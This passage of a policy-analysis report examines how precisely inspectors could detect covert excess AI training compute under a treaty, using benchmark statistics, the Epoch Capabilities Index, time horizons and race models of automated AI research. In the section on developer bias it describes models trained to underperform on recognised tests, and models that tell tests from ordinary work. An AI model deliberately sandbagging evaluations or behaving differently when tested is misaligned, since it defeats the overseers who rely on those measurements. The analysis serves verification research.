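Inspectors can reduce the noise by having each model answer every question several times. This averages out luck in the answers but not luck in the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. One of the variances in that example should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, the smallest detectable compute ratio then falls from about 12 to 3.7. An unlimited number of answers would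 only lower it to 3.

A test with related questions is less precise than one with the same number of independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled. For comparing models, DROP is about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions.

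Even a test as long as MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, becomes less precise as models approach full marks. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online post, illustrates this with a toy model in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, determines an AI system's place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. The post warns readers not to trust the exact numbers, but precision falls near full marks because the curve relating capability to score is S-shaped and flattens there.

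### Intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks, which should help. By the earlier conversion through time horizon, doubling compute adds about 3 ECI points. We can also estimate this from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' original scale and 20 points apart on the ECI. Doubling compute adds 0.12 units on the original scale, or 2.8 ECI points.

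Epoch AI has published 90% intervals for most models. GPT-5.4 scored 156.5 (154.6 to 158.4) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), which implies standard errors of about 1.1 and 1.8 points. If two models had independent errors of 1.1 points each, the smallest gap inspectors could reliably detect would be 4.5 points, which corresponds to a compute ratio of 2.8. With errors of 1.8 points each, it would be 7.1 points, or a ratio of about 5. Using the lowest and highest slopes from the Llama families instead of the mean widens the range of ratios to between 2.3 and 9.

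The calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the models' errors as independent. Uncertainty in the scale itself moves the scores of similar models up or down together. For some models, however, the intervals are much wider. Epoch AI requires results from only four benchmarks to score a model. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max spans 17 points, equivalent to about a fiftyfold difference in compute.

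In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The old method found the single set of scores that best fitted the data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives a range of plausible values for each score and the probability of each value. This allows direct comparisons between models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A treaty party could reasonably act on a probability of 99%, but 72% is weak evidence for an accusation.

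The revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. That is small for most purposes, but more than twice the effect of exceeding a cap by 10%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises how the new method handles perfect scores. On an S-shaped curve, a perfect score implies infinite capability, so analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower score, and the results depend on which one they choose. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on such details before anyone ran a test.

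They would also have to agree on which skills to measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a general score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. By 11 November, Astra's general score was 169. That 3-point increase is about what doubling compute would add, but it came from changes in the index or its data.

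### Intervals on time horizon

Time horizons are even less precise, because long tasks are expensive and METR has relatively few of them. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's 95% interval ran from about 1.8 to 20.4 hours.

Suppose two models each have an interval that wide on a logarithmic scale, with independent errors. Inspectors could then be confident of a difference only if one model's time horizon was at least 11 or 12 times the other's. At the two compute elasticities used so far, 0.454 and 0.62, that would take about 50 to 220 times as much compute. METR gives models the same tasks, so some of the error is shared. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable compute gap is a factor of 16 to 45, so inspectors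 still could not detect a doubling.

The estimates also depend on choices unrelated to the model. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, lists a study of how statistical assumptions change the results. It also lists a study that measured time horizons with different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

Evaluators may be unable to measure the upper limit of the strongest models' capabilities. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release and couldn't establish such a limit. It concluded that the results were consistent with ordinary progress, but relied partly on information from Anthropic. If two models both exceed a test's range, the test can't show which is better.

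New tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Inspectors would need about 150 to 260 tasks of the ideal length to detect a doubling of compute, which raises the success rate on such tasks by at most 12 to 16 percentage points. At the same cost per task, the human timings alone would come to at least $3–5 million. Inspectors could skip the timings if they only wanted to compare two models, but somebody would still have to write the tasks.

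### From a better score to more compute

Even a perfect measurement of capability wouldn't show how much compute produced it. What determines the result is effective compute, so a comparison reveals at most

compute ratio × efficiency ratio.

A model that performs as if it had four times the training compute may have had four times the compute, a training recipe four times as efficient, or twice the compute and a recipe twice as efficient.

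The smallest compute gap that inspectors can detect depends on how well they know the training recipe. If their estimate of the efficiency ratio has a standard error of a factor of 2, the smallest detectable compute ratio is 2^2.8 ≈ 7, even with perfect tests. It falls to 1.9 if the standard error is 25%, and to 1.3 if it is 10%. In the factor-of-2 case, including the uncertainty in the ECI raises the minimum from 7 to between 9 and 13.

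A factor of 2 isn't pessimistic, because at the central rates of algorithmic progress, 3.5x to 6x a year, six months of research makes training about 1.9 to 2.4 times as efficient. Inspectors would therefore have to know to within a few months how advanced a state's unpublished methods were. An inspector who inferred training compute from scores in the summer of 2025 would have suspected that GPT-5 used more compute than Grok 4, which scored lower even though it used around five times as much.

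Benchmarks also rank models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues. Inspectors could therefore correctly conclude that a declared model is stronger than its rivals without having a sound basis for saying that it used three times the compute.

Ho and colleagues note that scores can also depend on the prompt, the scaffold and the computation allowed per answer, and that their data from outside sources often used different set-ups for different models. OpenAI's Pro models, which spend more computation on each answer, scored 1.8 to 3.0 ECI points above the ordinary versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a model would need 1.5 to 2 times the training compute to gain as much. Evaluators therefore have to fix the computation allowed per answer to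 compare models fairly.

Developers can bias results in either direction. Epoch AI warns that some optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Under a treaty the incentive could reverse, because a state that had exceeded the cap would want its model to look no more capable than one trained within it. The state could train the model to underperform on tests, if the model could recognise them. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because something about the environment looked fake. The study wasn't about cheating on a treaty, but it suggests that inspectors can't assume a model will behave the same way in a test as in ordinary work.

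### Watching the pace of progress

Inspectors could follow a state's models over time and look for a sudden acceleration, instead of comparing two models. To test this idea, Ho and colleagues simulated a series of models whose capability suddenly began to improve faster, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They generated test scores, added noise, and estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. They then fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the best models, choosing the break date that fit best, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

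With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months if all the models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did, which suggests that a single cheat would be harder to detect. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

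The drawback is that the method often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on data with no acceleration, it flagged one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration were under way in one period out of ten and the method never missed it, a 38% false alarm rate would mean that only 23% of alarms were genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation, which seems about right.

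A secret doubling of compute would be harder to spot than these simulations suggest. A doubled pace of progress keeps widening the gap, whereas a single doubling of compute raises the next model's score by about 3 ECI points and adds nothing after that. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, so 3 points is about two and a half months of ordinary progress, and the model would look as if it had come out slightly early.

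The acceleration to that pace, from 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, is one of the clearest on record, and it came with a new training method. Inspectors who treated every acceleration as a sign of hidden compute would have made a serious mistake. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real models, they dated the acceleration to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model, and estimated it at 1.95x. This was just short of their 2x threshold, so the method wouldn't have flagged it.

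Recent data are just as hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and extending the 14-point trend from that score gives about 168 for November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. The extra 6 points could reflect four times the expected compute, a better training recipe, or luck, and Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single data point. Other measures also have short records. On WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it had little statistical power to detect a break in the trend.

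Inside access helps less than one might expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest so far to such an inspection. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including records of training compute.

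METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published report had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic was therefore hard to assess even though it had invited the evaluators in, and a state under suspicion would presumably cooperate less.

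### What would lower the limit

The easiest improvement is a larger test designed for the purpose. Inspectors would need thousands of independent questions, kept secret until the test and hard enough that lawful models get about half of them right. They would also need each model's result on every question, so that they could compare models on the same items. Ho and colleagues used average scores because question-level results weren't available for many benchmarks. If two models share a training recipe and differ only slightly in size, their results should be highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, about 290 questions would be enough to detect a doubling of compute, and about 15,000 to detect a 10% excess.

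An evaluation would show only whether one model is better than another. To infer compute from the result, inspectors would have to know the training recipe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give them the training code for monitored runs. With that code and the training data, they could train a series of small models, fit a scaling law, and predict how good a model trained at the cap should be, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss. The method wouldn't work if a state submitted one recipe and used another.

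Access to the loss would help most. Every token of text gives a measurement, so sampling error almost disappears. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.0024 nats. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens are independent, about 25 million tokens, or 100 megabytes of text, would be enough to detect that difference. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real number would be higher, but more text is easy to obtain.

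The limit would then come from differences between training runs. Two runs with the same code and the same compute end with slightly different losses because they start from different random numbers. If those losses had a standard deviation of just 0.002 nats, the minimum detectable ratio for a pair of runs would be about 1.4, however much text the inspectors used. Repeating the training run would reduce this error, but at 10²⁴ FLOP each repeat costs about a million dollars.

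Loss also doesn't measure what a state gains from reinforcement learning. Inspectors would need the training records for that phase. With these, they could count the compute directly instead of inferring it from the model's performance, though the count would have different kinds of error.

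## How AI-automated research could enlarge a small compute lead

A state could use extra compute to train a bigger model or to run AI systems that do AI research. Those systems would find better algorithms, which would make all of the state's compute more productive, including the compute that runs them. In the example below, a state with 10% more research compute than its rival gets from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts only about two weeks sooner. But research is moving so fast by then that the rival still has about a seventh of the distance to go. With twice its rival's research compute, the state finishes 3.6 months sooner, when the rival is less than halfway.

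### From experiments to algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues describe algorithmic progress with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. As algorithms improve, their percentage growth therefore slows unless the compute used for experiments grows too.

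If E grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Suppose two developers' experiments grow at the same rate, but one always has r times as much compute for them. Its algorithms end up r^(λ/β) times as efficient. If it also has r times the training compute, its effective compute is higher by a factor of

r × r^(λ/β) = r^(1 + λ/β).

The estimate of λ/β comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They divided the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of OpenAI's research inputs since late 2022. In natural logarithms, efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, its approximate share of research spending, so

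λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95.

A lasting advantage in compute then counts almost twice, once through training and once through research. The table applies the elasticity of time horizon used earlier, 0.454. (These and the later conversions are this report's own calculations.)

| Compute ratio | Task length, from training alone | Effective compute, from training and research | Task length, from training and research |
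|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | × 1.04 | × 1.2 | × 1.09 |
| 2 | × 1.4 | × 3.9 | × 1.8 |
| 10 | × 2.8 | × 89 | × 7.7 |
| 100 | × 8.1 | × 7,900 | × 59 |

The last two columns apply only if the advantage lasts and neither side learns from the other. A single secret training run brings at most the first gain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at today's growth rates, the gap between the current and eventual pace of progress halves within months. The gap would close more slowly under a treaty that limited research compute.

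The exponent of 1.95 also assumes that compute is the only thing limiting research. If human researchers matter too, and both states have the same number, their research inputs differ only because of compute. With compute's share of research input at 0.67, the exponent is 1 + 0.95 × 0.67 ≈ 1.64, and doubling compute raises effective compute about threefold. An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues assigns the 0.67 share to labour instead, which would lower the exponent to about 1.3.

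None of this involves AI doing research. If compute is the only bottleneck, a million automated researchers would add nothing, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out runaway progress from software alone.

### When progress feeds on itself

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI progress could plausibly keep getting faster on a fixed stock of chips, because each generation of AI would improve the software of the next. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

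They illustrate the idea with AIs that write research papers. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency would become infinite after 8 months. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is a factor of two, at which every doubling takes 2 months.

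A small compute lead matters much more if progress explodes than if it fizzles. Suppose one state has 10% more chips, runs 10% more AIs, and so goes through the same sequence 10% faster. If progress fizzles, its software ends up about 18% more efficient than its rival's. If progress explodes, the leading state reaches infinite efficiency after 7.3 months, when its rival has completed eight doublings and is still three weeks away. Physical limits would stop any real explosion well short of infinity, but the lead could become very large before then.

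Eth and Davidson measure the strength of the loop by the returns parameter, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this parameter is above 1. It equals λ/β in the ideas-production equation, with AI labour as the research input.

Eth and Davidson's evidence comes mostly from analyses by Epoch AI. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They think post-training and capability gains, which these figures largely miss, could each double the number. Their best guess for AI software is roughly 1 to 4.

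The data are weak. Many of the estimates measure research effort by counting published papers or authors. Ho and Whitfill point out that this misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough AI researchers, it would predict years of progress within minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

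### The shortage of experiments

The main objection is that software improved while compute was growing quickly, so extra researchers might achieve little without more chips for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill show that if compute accounts for two thirds of the research input and its supply is fixed, the returns parameter falls to a third of its previous value, because only the remaining third of the input responds to additional AI labour. All of their central estimates then drop below 1, the threshold for an explosion. Of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4, only values above 3 would still produce one.

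The limit is stricter still if researchers can't replace experiments beyond some point. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) works through a formula of this kind. Under a moderate assumption about how poorly researchers and experiments substitute for each other, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

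A commenter on the post objected that such formulas take today's mix of people and chips as a natural starting point. The commenter imagined a world with the same chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks a tenth as fast as a normal person. The same formula would imply that billions of fast superintelligences could barely improve on Bob, which is absurd. Replying to such criticism, Davidson agreed that it counts strongly against the simple formula, but he thought it had less force if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models.

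Eth and Davidson respond to the concern that scarce compute would limit research by noting that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But this helps only if small experiments are informative. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports research suggesting that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a state that broke a cap on training runs could do experiments that its rivals couldn't.

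Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accounts for these limits in a simulation that holds compute fixed. It estimates about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for signs that the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities:

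- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by one natural-log unit, or about 2.7-fold.

If the product of the three quantities exceeds 1, progress accelerates without further growth in chips or staff. They put the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. The second quantity, the increase in research effort from each extra point, must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

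The actual figure has been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when coding assistants had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR lists a more cautious estimate by Thomas Kwa, who infers from the eightfold rise in code merged per day that agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A speed-up of exactly two would be about 4% per point.

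The 15% threshold holds up fairly well when the inputs change. The conversion used earlier gives about 4.3 index points per log unit of compute instead of 6.5, which by itself would raise the threshold to 23%. But the same data imply that algorithms improve 6x a year instead of 3x, which brings the threshold back to 14%. The two changes offset each other because, as before, a lower estimate of the effect of compute means a higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

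The 9% figure is the less reliable one because it averages over a period when the effect was growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Heavy use doesn't prove large gains, but it suggests that the latest points have had a larger effect than the earlier ones.

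Even if the loop passes the threshold, it could stall again. AI may speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check, until the remaining parts limit the overall pace. Some improvements also have a small maximum gain. For example, if a piece of code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

An appendix covers algorithms that work only with enough training compute. In its extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. Once training compute stops growing, capability can't exceed the square of training compute, however good the research is. A state that secretly doubled its training compute would quadruple that limit.

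Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the calibration a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What ten times the effective compute brings

Effective compute is hard to interpret once AIs are better than any human researcher. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase lets a developer run three times as many copies of an AI researcher, with each copy thinking 1.25 times as fast and being about 1.2 standard deviations more able, based on the spread of ability among people in the same profession.

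The figure for ability comes partly from exams. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on them. Other comparisons gave between one and six standard deviations. Greenblatt calls the essay more speculative than usual.

At these rates, doubling effective compute gives 1.4 times as many copies, 7% more speed and about a third of a standard deviation more ability. Adding 10% gives 5% more copies, 1% more speed and a twentieth of a standard deviation more ability, which is too little to notice.

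Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would rise a millionfold in the first year after full automation. The AI workforce would start out equivalent to about a million of the best human researchers, and a year later it would be equivalent to four billion researchers, each far more able than any human.

Progress that fast would shrink leads measured in time. If both states improved a millionfold a year, the lag formula from earlier implies that twice the compute would give a lead of 18 days, and 10% more compute would give two and a half days. But each day would bring far more new capability than a day does now, so a government can't tell from a lead of a few days or weeks whether it is in danger.

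### A race from automated coding to top experts

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper on pausing AI development, has a simple model of this period. Gan uses it mainly to study how long a treaty can hold, but it also shows what a compute advantage does to a race. Capability F runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows according to

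dF/dt = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε.

The function φ(F) describes how much the current AI speeds up research. In Gan's calibration, research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The exponent ε on research compute is 0.5, so quadrupling that compute doubles the pace of research. Total compute doubles every six months, and a lab at full speed spends half of it on research. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. All of these are assumptions or judgements, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario.

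The time to finish for a state with r times the research compute follows in three steps:

1. The square root of compute doubles every 12 months. The research done by month t is therefore proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which reaches 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.828 at month 18. That is the amount of research needed to finish.
2. A state with r times the compute does research √r times as fast, so it finishes at the time T when √r × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.828.
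3. Solving for T gives T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.828/√r) months.

For r = 2, this is 12 × log₂(2.293) ≈ 14.4 months. By then, the rival has done 1/√r of the research it needs, which puts it at −log₁₀(1 − 0.9/√r) on the capability scale. The last column of the table repeats the calculation without feedback, assuming that better AI doesn't speed up research.

| Research compute ratio | Months to finish | Lead in months | Rival's position at that date | Rival's position without feedback |
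|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 15.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The feedback changes the capability gap that the lead represents, but not the lead in months. Both states pass through the same levels of capability and get the same help from AI at each level, so φ(F) cancels out of the finish time. At full speed, a state with the baseline compute takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and about three more to cover the second half. A rival that is a few months late can therefore be most of the scale behind.

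With a 10% compute advantage, feedback triples the gap at the finish, from 0.05 to 0.15. When the leader's AI makes research ten times as fast as at the start, the rival's AI makes it seven times as fast. With a twofold compute advantage, the rival's AI makes research less than three times as fast at that point.

The size of the gap depends on how much AI speeds up research. If research became a hundred times as fast over the period instead of ten times, a 10% advantage would leave the rival at 0.63 instead of 0.85. The scale is arbitrary, and no benchmark corresponds to a gap of 0.15, but the pattern would hold on any scale where progress speeds up sharply near the end.

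The 18-month baseline is also uncertain. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but in one there is a 10% chance that it lasts more than 3.6 years, and in another a 10% chance that it lasts more than 15.5 years. If the baseline is 36 months, a 10% compute advantage gives the leader a three-week lead, a twofold advantage five months, and a tenfold advantage 16 months. Changing the baseline does not change how far along the rival is when the leader finishes.

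It also stays the same if compute stops growing, as it might under a treaty. A state whose compute never grew would need about 32 months to finish. Ten per cent more compute would save it a month and a half, and twice as much would save it nine months. Freezing the chip supply on both sides would slow the race but lengthen the leader's head start.

### How the exponent changes the result

No direct evidence supports an exponent of exactly 0.5. The exponent would be higher if research depended mostly on experiments that can run in parallel, and lower if projects needed results from earlier ones. Each cell below gives the months to finish, followed by the rival's position at that date. The baseline is held at 18 months.

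| Exponent | 1.1 times the compute | 2 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.7; 0.92 | 15.7; 0.61 | 11.2; 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 17.5; 0.85 | 14.4; 0.44 | 7.9; 0.15 |
| 1 | 17.3; 0.74 | 13.0; 0.26 | 4.6; 0.04 |

A 10% compute advantage brings the finish forward by at most about three weeks. The capability gap is less certain, ranging from 0.08 to 0.26. If the leader has twice the compute, the rival still has well over a third of the scale to cover, even at the lowest exponent.

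### Shared ideas

These calculations assume that neither state learns from the other. Gan's full model lets a follower pick up ideas from the leader, closing about 10.6% of the capability gap each month. Gan chose that rate to fit the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped advancing.

Adding the same rate to the race above shrinks every gap. When the leader finishes, a rival with a 10% disadvantage is at 0.92 instead of 0.85, one with a twofold disadvantage is at 0.63 instead of 0.44, and one with a tenfold disadvantage is at 0.32 instead of 0.15. The rival with a twofold disadvantage finishes less than two months after the leader, about half the delay without sharing.

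Since rivals can't copy methods that a covert project keeps secret, the figures without sharing are the better guide to a secret lead.

### A hidden project with far fewer chips

A cheating state doesn't necessarily have more research compute than its rivals. In the earlier example, two states declare equal stocks of chips and one hides another 1.5%. If the treaty allows AI research on the declared chips and the hidden ones only add to them, the cheating state finishes two or three days early.

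A hidden project that has to work alone does much worse. It needs 33 months to cover the scale with a tenth of its rivals' research compute, and 48 months with 1.5%, while the open projects need 18. It can't win a race against lawful research running at full speed, however much its own AI helps.

The result reverses if the treaty stops the declared chips from doing capability research, because then only the hidden project keeps advancing. Suppose it starts behind the frozen frontier by the equivalent of six months of full-speed progress. With as much research compute as the leading project had before the pause, it passes the frontier after 4.4 months. With a tenth of that compute it takes 11 months, and with 1.5% it takes 21.

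These times assume that the hidden compute doubles every six months, which would be hard to do in secret. With a fixed number of chips, the two smaller projects would need 16 and 41 months. But the ratios are for research compute, and a hidden project could use all its chips for research, while an open lab in the model uses half. A project with 1.5% of the chips could therefore have 3% of the research compute.

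All of this requires AI that can already automate machine-learning engineering. A state limited to models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might be far from having such AI. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using stronger models that predate it, so the parties would have to consider how much research those models can already do.

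## When a covert compute advantage matters strategically

If complying states stop their research, even a hidden project with few chips can eventually overtake them. The danger to them depends on what the cheating state could do with its lead, and on whether the others could find the project and respond first.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the late 1980s, when they were negotiating START, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. According to Gan, a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify the treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating would be strategically significant, and having countermeasures ready in time. Because each country had thousands of warheads, hidden missiles would hardly matter unless there were enough to change the outcome of a war and the other side did not find them in time to respond.

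By the same test, a covert compute advantage is strategically significant if it could put the cheating state in a position that the others can't reverse, before they discover and answer it. The time they have for this is the response window. They are safe if

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheating state needs.

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to overtake the complying states. If those states take eight months to find it and two more to restart their own research, they have two months to spare. If the project needs only nine months, they restart a month too late.

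### Why a modest addition may not matter

Doubling training compute lets a model handle tasks only about 1.4 times as long. Complying states that keep improving their algorithms take five to seven months to match a model trained with double the compute.

The complying states may also learn from each other and from the cheating state. Plan A, presented in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A state that cheats under such a deal faces many strong competitors that share their discoveries.

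A hidden project would also be far smaller than the lawful ones. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In the scenario branch that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has only about 500,000, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

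| Size of the hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Scenario branch | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

The two chip figures differ at least partly because the median of 1.5 million doesn't account for detection, as one of the plan's authors pointed out. Larger diversions leave more traces, so the projects that escape detection are probably smaller than the projects that states attempt. A story also has to use a single number, and 500,000 is well inside the range. The 1.5% in *Introducing Plan A* is slightly above the top of the range, so it describes a bad case for the inspectors rather than a typical one.

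The hidden share would also shrink as lawful compute grew. By 2032, when Plan A's American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents, a hidden stock that had stayed at 500,000 would equal 0.01% of that cap.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. In the scenario branch, the hidden project seems to build AI that surpasses top human experts in about 2043 and to reach superintelligence in about 2044. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the forecasters calculate that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They still treat this as a deadline, and it is one of their reasons for not letting the slowdown last indefinitely.

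### Why a year's work might take ten

Those dates baffled a reader of the scenario, who asked why a covert project should take more than ten years to do roughly one year's remaining work, especially when everyone else's research is public. The two governments make the deal in 2029, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in their announcement of the scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

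One author replied that compute largely determines the pace of progress and that the hidden project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research when the deal begins, so 500,000 hidden chips amount to 0.5% of the world's research compute.

Gan's formula for research speed, with its exponent of 0.5 on research compute, offers a way to check this reply. If both sides' compute stays constant and no ideas leak, a project with a share s of the compute needs (1/s)^0.5 years to do one year's work. The table shows how the answer changes with the exponent. (These and the later conversions are this report's own calculations.)

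| Hidden chips | Share of research compute | Years needed, exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 3.8 | 14 | 200 |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 2.9 | 8 | 67 |
| 2.8 million | 2.8% | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |

At an exponent of 0.5, the scenario's hidden project needs 14 years, which fits a date of 2044 if it starts in 2030. The forecasters use their own model, so the close match may be luck, but a delay of more than a decade is reasonable on these assumptions. Other assumptions shorten it considerably. With an exponent of 0.25 and the median stock of chips, the project needs less than three years. Comparing the project with all the world's research chips also overstates the lawful side's advantage, because competing companies divide those chips and repeat much of each other's work. If one company with a fifth of them could have finished in a year, 500,000 hidden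 chips would take about six years at an exponent of 0.5.

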